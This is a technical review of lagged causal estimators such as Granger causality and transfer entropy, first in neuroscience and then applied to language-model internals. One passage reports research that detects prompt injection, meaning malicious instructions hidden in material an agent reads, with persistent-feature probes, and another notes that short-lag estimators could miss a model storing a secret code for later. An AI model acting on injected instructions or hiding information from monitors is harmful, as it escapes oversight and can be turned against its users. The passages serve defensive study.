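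If z is recorded, the researcher can add its past to both models, and this conditional version of Granger causality is correctly zero in this example. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) makes the same point for transfer entropy, which produces many false links in tree-shaped networks unless it is conditioned on the right variables. Conditioning on a recorded intermediate signal also removes the influence that reaches the target through it, so the result is closer to a direct effect than to a total effect.

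But conditioning can make a real influence look small. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, worked out by how much for linear systems. They compare the relative increase in error variance after dropping the source, which is 0.64 in the lag-three example, with the response that the system's equations give for a typical change in the source. For two signals and one time step,

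relative increase in error = response × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between source and target. With a correlation of 0.6, the Granger measure misses 36% of the response, and with 0.9 it misses 81%. The lag-three example has no such loss because xₜ₋₃ is uncorrelated with the earlier values of y.

Conditioning on more variables can only increase the loss of measured influence. Cattafesta and colleagues simulated a disturbance that moves down a chain of eight cells. Its effect on the fourth cell was greatest 14 to 15 steps after it started in the first. At that lag, conditioning on the other cells lowered the measured influence by 36.6%, because cells further down the chain already held delayed copies of the first cell's signal.

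Cattafesta and colleagues analyzed resting-state brain scans of ten people, covering 80 regions. The loss averaged 39.4% when they conditioned only on the receiving region and 73.0% when they also conditioned on all the other regions. However, they calculated the response from a linear model fitted to the same recordings, so the 73% is a difference between two ways of summarizing that model and doesn't show how those brains would respond to stimulation.

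### Estimating the delay

Ordinary transfer entropy combines all the source's past values and doesn't say which one mattered. Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*, estimate it separately for each possible delay u and choose the delay with the highest value. *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*, which uses this estimator on brain recordings, gives the formula

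T(u) = I(yₜ ; state of x at t − u | state of y at t − 1).

I is mutual information, and a "state" is a set of recent values that together predict the signal's future as well as possible.

Earlier versions conditioned on the state of y at t − u, which leaves out what y did between t − u and t − 1. The estimator can therefore count information already present in y as information arriving from x. The table compares the two versions on the lag-three example and gives the total effect of raising x by 1 at a single moment.

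| Delay | Total effect on y | T(u), in nats | Older version, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.247 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.009 |

T(u) identifies the delay exactly, but it does not measure the total effect at each lag. Raising x still changes y by 0.4 after four steps, yet T(u) is zero at that lag because it conditions on yₜ₋₁, which already contains the influence of x.

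Wibral and colleagues proved that T(u) is highest at the true delay. The source's influence has not yet reached the target at a shorter delay, and is already part of the target's past at a longer one. Once the target's previous state and the source's state at the true delay are known, the source's state at any other delay adds nothing about yₜ, so it can't carry more information about yₜ than the state at the true delay does.

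The proof also covers signals that influence each other. But it assumes that the researcher observes both systems without noise, that the systems are not perfectly synchronized, and that no route from source to target bypasses the states in the formula.

In simulations with 150,000 data points each, the method recovered a single delay of 20 steps. With five delays of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 steps, it produced peaks near the first four but only a shoulder near the last, probably because the target had already received most of the same information over the shorter delays. For two chaotic systems that influenced each other after 45 and 75 steps, both estimates were within one step of the true delay, while the older version gave wrong answers. The direction that seemed stronger switched at a delay of about 65 steps, so a study that compared the two directions at only one delay could have picked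 either as dominant.

The method also gave false positives when a signal fed back on itself. In one test, x affected its own future after 75 steps and affected y after 45. At any given time, y therefore contained information about x 30 steps later, so the method detected an influence of y on x that did not exist. Including enough of x's past would remove the error in principle, but estimating entropy with that many variables is unreliable.

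An alternative measure, momentary information transfer, also conditions on the source's earlier values. Wibral and colleagues showed that this can select the wrong delay if the source's values largely repeat its earlier ones, because it removes the information that reached the target.

Delays can also help identify indirect effects. If x reaches z after 2 steps, z reaches y after 3, and x seems to reach y after 5, x may affect y only through z. *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions* uses estimated delays in this way. Matching delays don't prove that the effect is indirect, since a direct connection could also take 5 steps.

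### Searching over variables and lags

With many signals, conditioning on every past value of every variable needs too much data. PCMCI, which Jakob Runge and colleagues developed, looks for a small set of values to condition on. It has two stages:

1. For each target, start with all past values up to a maximum lag. Remove any value that is independent of the target once the strongest remaining candidates are known.
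2. Test each possible link again, conditioning on the candidates that stage 1 kept for the target and on those it kept for the source.

In the lag-three example, xₜ₋₄ is correlated with yₜ but adds no information once yₜ₋₁ is known, so the first stage can remove xₜ₋₄. With enough data, only yₜ₋₁ and xₜ₋₃ remain. The second stage guards against the false links that tend to appear between slowly changing signals.

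PCMCI assumes that the recordings include every common cause, that all influences take at least one time step, and that the maximum lag is long enough. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that no two influences cancel so exactly that a real cause appears independent of its effect. The variant PCMCI+ allows influences within a single time step, and L-PCMCI allows unrecorded common causes. The independence test adds its own assumptions. For example, a test based on linear correlation can miss a purely nonlinear influence.

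### Convergent cross mapping

Granger causality can fail completely in a deterministic system. If x drives y, the past of y may already contain everything the past of x could add to the prediction, so F is zero even though x influences y. George Sugihara and colleagues introduced convergent cross mapping in 2012 to handle this case.

Convergent cross mapping tests whether x drives y by estimating x from the history of y. If x drives y, that history should contain traces of x. The researcher takes a short stretch of y, finds other moments when y behaved similarly, and averages the values of x at those moments. If this average matches the actual value of x, that is evidence that x drives y. The match should improve as the recording gets longer and then level off, which is why the method is called "convergent". Trying different time offsets between the two signals gives an estimate of the delay.

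The method assumes that both signals belong to one mostly deterministic system that keeps returning to similar states, and that the recording is long and clean enough to find those returns. The lag-three example violates the first assumption because its x is pure noise. The method also can't identify the direction of influence when coupling is so strong that y simply follows x, because each signal can then reconstruct the other.

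### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling begins with equations for how the parts of a system interact, instead of asking which signal predicts which. In the version that Karl Friston and colleagues published for brain imaging in 2003, the activity z of several brain regions follows

dz/dt = (A + Σ uⱼBⱼ)z + Cu.

Here u is a set of known inputs, such as a picture shown to the person in the scanner. A contains the connections between regions, Bⱼ the changes that input j makes to those connections, and C the direct effects of the inputs. The scanner detects changes in blood flow, which follow brain activity slowly, so a second set of equations converts the activity into the measured signal. The researcher fits models with different patterns of connections and compares how well each explains the data, with a penalty for complexity.

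If none of the candidates resembles the real wiring, the best one can still be badly wrong. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, consider the method unsuitable for exploration because each hypothesis needs independent support. They recommend Granger causality instead, since it only requires that a linear model with noise describe the signals reasonably well.

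Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014) connected the two approaches in *Granger causality revisited* by deriving the Granger causality that a given dynamic causal model implies. They used this to show that the usual estimates can become unreliable when slow, nearly unstable activity dominates a system, or when the measurements are noisy.

### Gradients of a forecasting transformer

A newer approach trains a transformer to forecast the recorded signals and takes the gradient of its forecast with respect to each past value. The result describes causes in the recorded system, not the influence of one internal state of the transformer on another. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, proved that such gradients can identify the true causes. For a target y and a past value xⱼ, they define

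Hⱼ = average of (∂ log p(y | all past values) / ∂xⱼ)².

By the theorem, Hⱼ is positive exactly when xⱼ is a direct cause of y. In the lag-three example, H is 0.25 for yₜ₋₁ and 0.64 for xₜ₋₃, the squares of their coefficients 0.5 and 0.8, and zero for everything else. Like T(u), H is zero for xₜ₋₄, even though changing that value would change y.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- Unrecorded influences may not create a link between the target and values that don't cause it, once the true causes are known.
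- Every cause acts after at least one time step.
- The model's window is long enough to include all the causes.
- The system is faithful, so real influences never cancel exactly.

It also needs smooth probability distributions and inputs that can vary at least partly independently. If one past value were always an exact copy of another, no forecast could show which was the cause.

The proof is short. If xⱼ is not a cause, then y doesn't depend on it once the causes are known, so the gradient is zero everywhere. Conversely, if the gradient is zero everywhere, then y is independent of xⱼ given all other past values, which faithfulness rules out for a true cause.

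Wang and colleagues argue that exact cancellation almost never happens, because it requires very particular coefficients. This argument is convincing for coefficients drawn at random, but less so for systems that regulate themselves. A good thermostat, for example, keeps indoor temperature almost independent of the weather because its heating cancels the effect of the cold.

The theorem doesn't fully support the word "inherently" in the title, because it applies to any model that has learned the exact probabilities, not just transformers. In practice, Wang and colleagues also depart from the theorem by replacing the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient, and by keeping only a fixed number of the highest-scoring causes for each target. Choosing that number well requires some idea of how many causes there are.

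Tests of the transformer method used simulated systems with up to 50 variables and up to a million time steps. The method generally did better than PCMCI, standard Granger tests and several other methods when the systems were nonlinear, had long lags or changed over time. In simple linear systems, older methods could do well with less data. Unrecorded variables caused false links, and the errors increased with the number of these variables. Running L-PCMCI on the links the transformer had found removed many of these errors.

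Wang and colleagues also changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the change in the forecast closely matched the gradient score. This supports the claim that the scores describe the trained model. But the test can't confirm that the model had learned the right causes, because they didn't change the simulated system itself.

Attention weights were a poor substitute for gradients in the four-layer transformers, though they worked much better in those with one layer. Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* with a transformer designed to avoid this problem. It first processes each neuron's history separately, so only one attention step can combine information from different neurons. On 160 simulated networks, the weights from that step identified connections about as well as standard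 Granger causality with 5 or 10 neurons, and clearly better with 20 or 40. These simulations included recordings of every neuron, which are rarely available for a brain.

### The dispute over Granger causality in neuroscience

Stokes and Purdon (2017) used simulations with known connections to argue that Granger causality is often unreliable and misleading in neuroscience. They studied a version that measures influence separately at each frequency, because much of neuroscience studies rhythms in brain activity.

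In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) repeated an earlier simulation 100 times. It had three signals, with the first driving the second and the second driving the third. They confirmed that fitting the full and restricted models separately gave strongly biased estimates with 3 lags, the true number, and very variable ones with 20.

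The errors come from the restricted model. Even if three lags are enough to model all the signals together, a model of only some of them usually needs infinitely many. The lag-three example avoids this only because x has no memory. The solution is to fit the full model once and calculate the restricted model from it. Faes and colleagues found that this gave accurate results in the same simulation. Barnett, Barrett and Seth also found much less bias and variance, and pointed out that their widely used software already worked this way. Stokes and Purdon's *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al.* (2017) accepted the solution, but noted that many researchers still fit separate models.

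The second objection is that Granger causality can miss differences in how the receiver behaves. Stokes and Purdon simulated a signal with a 50 Hz rhythm that drove a receiver with its own rhythm at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The three receivers behaved differently, but Granger causality was identical for all of them. It therefore leaves out much of what researchers want to know when they are trying to explain the receiver's rhythm.

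Barnett and colleagues replied that Granger causality measures information flow, not the mechanism behind it, and that dynamic causal modelling is the tool for studying mechanisms. Faes and colleagues considered the result reasonable and showed that combining a related measure with the receiver's frequency spectrum recovers how much of the receiver's rhythm comes from the sender. Stokes and Purdon answered that researchers tend to interpret "information flow" as a mechanism anyway.

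The second objection matters for delayed effects even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose the coefficient of yₜ₋₁ in the lag-three example rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Granger causality stays at 0.495, because x improves the one-step prediction by the same amount, but the total effect of x on y ten steps later rises from 0.006 to 0.38. How long an effect lasts depends on how strongly the receiver depends on its own past, and Granger causality doesn't reflect this.

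### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early game consoles. They knew the chip's full wiring and recorded all 3,510 transistors while it started three games. To imitate recordings from brain tissue, they added up the switching activity within each of several regions of the chip, then calculated conditional Granger causality between the regions.

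| Granger result | Actual design |
|---|---|
| The decoders influence the status bits | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other in Donkey Kong | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't influence the registers in Pitfall | Wrong, it does |

The method therefore reported a false connection and missed a real one. The test was hard because a processor is deterministic and follows a clock, whereas the standard Granger model is linear and includes random noise. Summing signals across many transistors also hides the individual signals that carry the information. But brain recordings often combine signals from many cells in the same way, so the errors are relevant to neuroscience.

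Jonas and Kording also disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, while disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Some transistors affected only one game. These perform simple operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The intervention correctly measured each transistor's effect on starting the games, but that effect alone was not enough to identify the transistor's function.

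### Comparison with direct stimulation

A stronger test in a living animal compares the estimates with the effects of stimulating a neuron. The roundworm *C. elegans* suits this test because it has only about 300 neurons and scientists have mapped their connections. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues published an atlas of how signals spread through the neurons in its head. They activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded.

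The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act without a direct connection. The wiring diagram is therefore an incomplete ground truth for testing lagged estimators, even in an animal this simple.

In *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) fitted and evaluated a simulation of the worm using 168 stimulated neurons and 1,141 high-confidence pairs from the atlas, with responses measured over 10 seconds. Researchers could use the same pairs to test a lagged estimator. They would calculate Granger causality or transfer entropy from recordings without stimulation, rank the pairs, and check whether the highest-ranked ones also respond most strongly to stimulation.

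Both sides of the comparison would need to measure the same type of effect. Stimulating a neuron reveals its total effect, whereas conditional Granger causality is closer to a direct effect. A pair of neurons with a strong response and a low Granger score could therefore reflect an indirect connection rather than an error. Summing the effects along all paths through a fitted linear model would give a predicted total effect to compare with the response at each lag.

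## Lagged estimators applied to language models

A language model computes new internal states at every token, so researchers can record its activity as thousands of time series, one for each attention head, neuron or feature. Yet studies that calculate Granger causality or transfer entropy directly between these series seem to be very rare, if any exist.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) uses Granger causality in a theory of language models. It treats the prompt as the source and a later token as the target, so the prompt Granger-causes the output whenever it changes that token's probabilities. Any model that uses its prompt meets this condition at every step, and the condition doesn't distinguish one internal state from another. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) measures activations but treats depth as time. At the last token, correlations between successive layers grew with depth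 while their mutual information fell. Both measurements compare layers at the same token position, so they don't measure effects on later positions.

Transfer entropy between complete states would probably not be very useful. In forced text, every internal state is a fixed function of the tokens up to its position. If the target's past states are detailed enough to reveal those tokens, they also determine the source's entire past, so the source adds no information and transfer entropy is zero whether or not the source has an effect. Reducing each state to a single number can make the result positive, but the result then depends on what that number leaves out.

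### Time-delayed mutual information

The studies closest to the neuroscience methods use time-delayed mutual information. For two series X and Y, it is

I(Xₜ, Yₜ ; Xₜ₊₁, Yₜ₊₁),

the information that their current values give about their next values. Unlike transfer entropy, it doesn't condition on the target's past, so it includes what each series reveals about its own future.

Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources carry about one target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. The table shows a pure case of each, where A and B are random bits.

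| Target | Bits from A alone | Bits from B alone | Bits from both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals A, and B is a copy of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Equals A, and B is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| Equals 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In general, all the parts can be present at once:

- information from both = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic
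- information from A alone = redundant + unique to A
- information from B alone = redundant + unique to B

These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule for measuring redundancy, and different rules give different answers.

Integrated information decomposition applies the same split to the current and next time steps. Each of the four types of information can become any of the four at the next step, which gives 16 parts. The synergy-to-synergy part is the information that, at each step, only the pair together reveals.

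### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied this method to attention heads. They gave models prompts from six categories, such as grammar correction and basic arithmetic, and had them generate 100 tokens per prompt. At each token, they recorded the norm (length) of every head's output vector.

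Researchers calculated the synergy-to-synergy and redundancy-to-redundancy parts for each pair of attention heads at a lag of one token. They averaged each part over all pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads on both averages, and took the difference between the two ranks. Heads in the middle layers had the most synergy relative to redundancy in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

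Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads from most to least synergistic and compared the effect with that of removing them in five random orders. They kept the tokens that the intact model had generated and measured the change in predictions as the KL divergence averaged over the response. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than the random orders did. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

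The removal test forced the text but removed the heads at every position, including the one where each prediction was made, so the result combines immediate and delayed effects. It also doesn't separate synergy from depth, because the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and the random ones come from all layers. Comparing heads within the same layer would separate synergy from depth.

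*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to models solving ten GSM8K problems. It also used head norms at a lag of one, and it estimated the information by treating the series as Gaussian. In five models from three families, the middle layers again had the most synergy. Using the norms of MLP outputs instead gave a more gradual pattern, with synergy increasing towards the later middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, followed by random heads and then redundant heads.

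### What the synergy scores leave out

A norm contains no information about direction. If a head writes (1, 0) for one rhyme and (0, 1) for another, the norm is 1 both times, although the content is different. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is therefore a simplification.

An estimator with a lag of one measures only effects between neighbouring tokens. In the earlier example where x affects y after three steps, it would detect how y depends on its own past but miss the effect of x. It could also miss a model storing a secret code and retrieving it hundreds of tokens later.

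Averaging over pairs can hide a strong connection between two particular heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a head that shares 1 bit of synergy with one other head, and none with the remaining 1,022, averages about 0.001 bits. The average also includes pairs that can't influence each other through the cache, such as two heads in the same layer.

The decomposition has a more basic problem, which is that two unrelated heads can get a high synergy score. Suppose the norms of two heads vary independently, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value one token later. For Gaussian series, each norm then gives

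−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats

about its own next value and nothing about the other's. The total is 1.02 nats. Zhang and colleagues define redundancy as the smallest of the mutual informations involved. With that rule, their formulas assign all 1.02 nats to the synergy-to-synergy part and none to redundancy-to-redundancy. The other 14 parts, some of them negative, add up to zero.

This happens because the rule compares only how much information each head gives, not what that information is about. Each head gives 0.51 nats about the pair's future, so the rule counts both as the same information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a similar rule, so their scores may have the same problem.

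The middle layers may therefore contain heads whose activity persists and varies independently, without combining information. Removing these heads could still do more damage than removing heads that duplicate one another, so the ablation results fit this explanation too. Pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt could test this, because any synergy that remained could not come from an interaction between the heads.

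### Skipping a layer only while the model reads the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also measured delayed influence by intervention. They skipped one layer while Qwen3 8B processed the prompt, then restored it and let the model generate its answer. The layer works normally during generation, so the skip can affect the answer only through what the model computed from the prompt. Like Csordás and colleagues, they measured how much the vectors added by later layers changed, relative to the vectors' usual length.

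Zhang and colleagues found that skipping middle layers generally caused the largest changes. Csordás and colleagues also found that late layers have little delayed effect, but they attributed more of the effect to the earliest layers. Zhang and colleagues averaged each layer's vectors over the sequence before comparing them, so opposite changes at two tokens could cancel. Csordás and colleagues took the largest change at any token, which avoids this.

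Zhang and colleagues describe the model as decoding normally after the skip. It is therefore unclear whether the model produced the same tokens as it would have without the skip, and whether the influence travelled only through the cache.

In another test, they subtract an earlier layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measure the change at generated tokens. This is weaker evidence of a delayed effect, because the subtraction also removes the earlier layer's contribution at the token where they measure the change.

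### Links between concepts at different tokens

Norms don't show what information a state contains. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, instead fitted a model of how concepts in a state depend on other concepts, both at the same token and at earlier ones. Each state is a linear combination of concepts, and the strength of concept i at token t is

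zᵢ(t) = Σ Bᵢⱼ(τ) zⱼ(t − τ) + Σ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) + noise.

The first sum covers all concepts j and lags τ, and B contains the delayed links. M contains the links within a token, which must not form loops.

Many different sets of concepts and links could reproduce the same states. Song and colleagues give four conditions under which the data allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the concepts:

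- The concepts have a smooth joint probability distribution that is positive everywhere.
- Earlier concepts change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
- Links are sparse, so that no concept has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.
- Two concepts linked at the same token don't have exactly the same delayed causes.

The first three conditions identify the concepts, and the fourth is also needed to identify the links. The result also requires choosing the solution with the fewest links.

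Song and colleagues fitted the model by training an autoencoder with penalties that favour small noise terms and few links. On artificial data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered concepts correlated with the true ones at about 0.9. An earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

The method was then tested on text with known patterns, such as court documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". The score is the coefficient of the strongest relevant link divided by the standard deviation of all coefficients.

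| Text | Sparse autoencoder plus regression | Song and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

The comparison is probably biased towards the new model. Its penalty on links pushes most coefficients towards zero, which reduces the standard deviation and raises the score even if the relevant link is no stronger.

In Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues looked for links between concepts at lags of up to 20 tokens. They found one from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. For each pair of concepts, they kept only the largest coefficient over all lags, so the summary doesn't show the lag at which it occurred.

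Both concepts in each link come from the same layer, and the text was forced, so by the reachability rule the earlier concept can't affect the later one. The links must instead come from patterns in the text and from lower-layer states that feed both concepts. These shared causes violate the assumption that the noise terms are independent. Linking concepts in one layer to concepts in a higher layer would at least describe possible influences.

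### Persistence without influence

The same rule applies when a state resembles earlier states in its own layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this resemblance with the autocorrelation

c(τ) = average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T).

Here φ(T) is a layer's state at position T, after subtracting the average state and scaling so that the average squared length is 1. In five language models, the sum of c(τ) over lags grew with layer depth.

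Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute this growth to features that stay active longer in deeper layers. They first tested the idea on artificial 32-token sequences, where each hidden symbol generates two symbols at the level below. The higher a symbol is in the resulting tree, the more tokens it influences. In a transformer trained on these sequences, autocorrelation fell in steps at the lags where a hidden symbol's influence ends. The persistence of these symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation in layer 4.

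In the language models, sparse-autoencoder features also tended to stay active for longer in deeper layers. Shuffling the positions largely removed this trend, so it does not just reflect how often features are active. Part of the autocorrelation came from each text's average state, which does not depend on lag. After subtracting that average, autocorrelation levelled off in the second half of the network instead of rising steadily with depth.

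Removing one persistent feature from the recorded states reduced autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, while removing a non-persistent one reduced it by at most 0.7%. The formula subtracts the feature from the earlier states but leaves the later state unchanged, so the reduction measures only how much the feature contributes to the correlation, not its effect on the model.

Persistent features can produce strong lagged dependence even when earlier states have no influence on later ones. Suppose the layer 20 state at every token records whether a text is about law or cooking, computed from lower-layer states at the opening words. The states at tokens 50 and 150 are then perfectly correlated, but changing the first has no effect on the second.

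Persistence can also produce a false positive in a Granger test. Suppose two heads don't affect each other but both record the same lasting topic signal, with separate random noise at each token, and that the signal and each head's noise have variance 1. Predicting one head from its own previous value gives an error variance of 1.5. Adding the other head's previous value lowers this to 1.33, so Granger causality at a lag of one is ln(1.5/1.33), or about 0.12.

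Dependence and influence can change in opposite directions with depth. Autocorrelation rises towards the late layers, but Csordás and colleagues could skip those layers' contributions with little effect on later tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether autocorrelation predicts a transformer's response to a changed state. They point out that a transformer is unlike some physical systems at equilibrium, where natural fluctuations predict how the system responds to a small push.

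*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the states at the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of a state's variance, and that the autocorrelation at a given lag depends on the position in the text. An estimator that combines all positions therefore averages over different relationships.

### Features with their own timescales

Some features persist much longer than others. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the rise in a feature's direction remained a given number of tokens after the feature became active. The rise faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. Persistence therefore depends partly on the document beyond the current sentence.

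They then built an autoencoder that learns a timescale for each feature. It keeps a running value h, which it updates with the feature's new activity a:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t).

If the feature receives no new activity, h halves after one token when λ is 0.5, and after about 69 tokens when λ is 0.99. Most of the learned timescales were short. The slowest 1% of features carried information about the subject of the text, although training used no subject labels.

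Luo and colleagues tested the features on prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads. They ran transcripts of failed attacks through Gemma 2 2B and trained probes at the end of the untrusted passage to detect the injection. Up to 350 tokens later, the probe on slow features retained a clearer signal than the probes on fast or ordinary features, whose accuracy fell towards chance.

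The running value h is part of the autoencoder, so it would carry the signal forward even if the signal had vanished from Gemma's states. The result therefore doesn't establish that Gemma's states retained the injected signal. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal comes both from h and from Gemma activating the same features again. Resetting h at the end of the passage would separate these sources.

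Luo and colleagues also asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred, and they changed its state at the last token of the question. Pushing the state along the slow features' directions had the largest and most consistent effect on the answer. But they made the change where Gemma answers, so the lag is zero. To test for a delayed effect, they would need to change the features at the injection and ask the question later. They also note that Gemma only read the transcripts, so the test doesn't show that persistent features affected the original agent's actions.

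### Semantic transfer entropy

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, applied the idea of transfer entropy to conversations. They used a language model to measure how much one speaker's earlier messages help predict the other's next message. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the model on the conversation and record the log-probability of each token in the target message.
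2. Run it again on the same tokens, but block the target message from attending to the source speaker's recent messages.
3. Subtract the second log-probability from the first and average over the target's tokens, in bits.

One study used Llama 3.2 3B, with a window of 16 turns, to analyze 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Semantic transfer entropy was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. Including the persuader's messages in the model's context made each of the persuadee's tokens about 3.2 times as probable on average, while including the persuadee's messages made the persuader's tokens about 3.5% more probable. The persuader had the larger influence in 98% of the conversations.

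Ordinary transfer entropy compares predictions from recorded data without changing the system. Semantic transfer entropy intervenes on the language model by applying attention knockout to forced text. The resulting difference in log-probability is a causal effect of the blocked connections on the model's predictions, even if neither speaker influenced the other.

The method does not capture the source's total effect, because other messages can still attend to the source and relay its information to the target. It also blocks all the source's messages in the window together, so it gives one number instead of a lag profile. Blocking one message at a time would show how the effect changes with distance.

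As with other uses of attention knockout, some of the 1.70 bits could come from disturbing the model, especially if the block covers the first token of the text.

The values also depend on the language model. In artificial conversations, the average transfer from flexible speakers to rigid ones was 0.51 bits per token with Llama 3.2 3B, 0.44 with Mistral 7B and 0.39 with Phi-3 mini. All three gave a lower value in the opposite direction. Goodall and colleagues therefore recommend using the same model throughout a study. They add that conclusions about the speakers themselves require the usual Granger assumptions, including that no shared topic or background drives what both people say.

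## The methods compared on cases with known answers

When patching and transfer entropy disagree about a language model, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the model works. The methods are easier to judge on a system small enough to work out by hand, or on a transformer built to carry out a known algorithm. Two limits on lagged estimators also follow from the transformer's design alone.

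### Conditioning on the text

As noted earlier, the tokens up to a position determine every internal state there. Conditioning on the text therefore makes transfer entropy zero for every pair of states, including pairs in which the later state reads the earlier one. For a source X and a target state yₜ, it is

I(yₜ ; past of X | tokens up to t−1) = H(past of X | tokens up to t−1) − H(past of X | tokens up to t−1, and yₜ).

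Both terms on the right are zero because the tokens determine the past of X. This is also true in free generation, where the next token is random but the earlier tokens still determine the states before it.

Conditioning on only part of the text leaves some uncertainty about X, but only because the other tokens are unknown. Those tokens may also affect the target through routes that bypass X. If they do, they are common causes of X and the target, and the estimate mixes their influence with X's. Adding random noise to X would give it some variation of its own, but that is an intervention.

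### Pairs of heads that cannot influence each other

The reachability rule gives a simple test for lagged estimates. In forced text, a head cannot affect heads in the same layer or a lower one at later tokens. Any such effect in an estimate must therefore come from a pattern in the text or a common cause, as with the links between concepts in Pythia 160M.

In Llama 3.1 8B, 52% of head pairs can serve as controls in this way. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,047,552 ordered pairs of different heads. In 539,648 of them, the target head is in the same layer as the source or a lower one. If an estimator scores these pairs as high as the others, it is probably measuring properties of the text rather than the source head's effect.

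A quick version of the test is to run the estimator in both directions. Two heads that record the same lasting topic, as in the earlier example, have a Granger causality of 0.12 each way. An effect in at least one of those directions is impossible, whichever layers the heads are in.

The test can expose false positives, but it can't confirm that the remaining estimates are right. Subtracting the average score of the impossible pairs doesn't correct those estimates, since some pairs have stronger common causes than others. The text should come from a source other than the model being tested. If the model wrote it, a late-layer state may have helped choose the later tokens, and the dependence could reflect a real effect from the original run.

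### Four cases with random bits

In the following cases, every state holds a single bit. The random bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Patching flips the source's bit. The gradient is the derivative of the target's formula, with the bits treated as ordinary numbers. Path tracing lists the connections from source to target and scores each by patching it alone. Transfer entropy compares each target state with the states one position earlier.

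#### Two heads that copy the same token

Suppose the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on are random bits. Head X copies the previous token and head Y copies the token before that:

xₜ = wₜ₋₁, and yₜ = wₜ₋₂.

Y's own past contains only older tokens, so it leaves a full bit of uncertainty about yₜ. But xₜ₋₁ is also wₜ₋₂, so X's past predicts yₜ perfectly. Transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, the highest possible value, even though neither head reads the other. Patching X changes nothing, the gradient is zero, and there is no route to trace.

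Suppose that Y is in a higher layer and does read X, so that yₜ = xₜ₋₁. The recordings are identical to those from the first model, because xₜ₋₁ equals wₜ₋₂ in both. No estimator that uses only these recordings can tell the two models apart, however long the text is. Conditioning on the tokens removes the false result in the first model, but it also removes the true one in the second.

#### A target that needs either of two copies

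Let a and c be copies of the same random bit, and let the target be 1 if at least one of them is 1:

y = a + c − ac.

The derivative with respect to a is 1 − c. When both copies are 1, changing a to 0 leaves the target at 1, and the derivative is 0. When both are 0, changing a to 1 raises the target to 1, and the derivative is 1. Damaging and restoring therefore give different results. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) uses the term "overdetermination" for cases with several sufficient causes, and argues that interventions on one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

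Pairwise transfer entropy is 1 bit from each of the copies, a and c, since each predicts the target perfectly. Conditioning on the other copy lowers it to zero. If a and c are instead independent bits, the pairwise transfer entropy from each is 0.31 bits.

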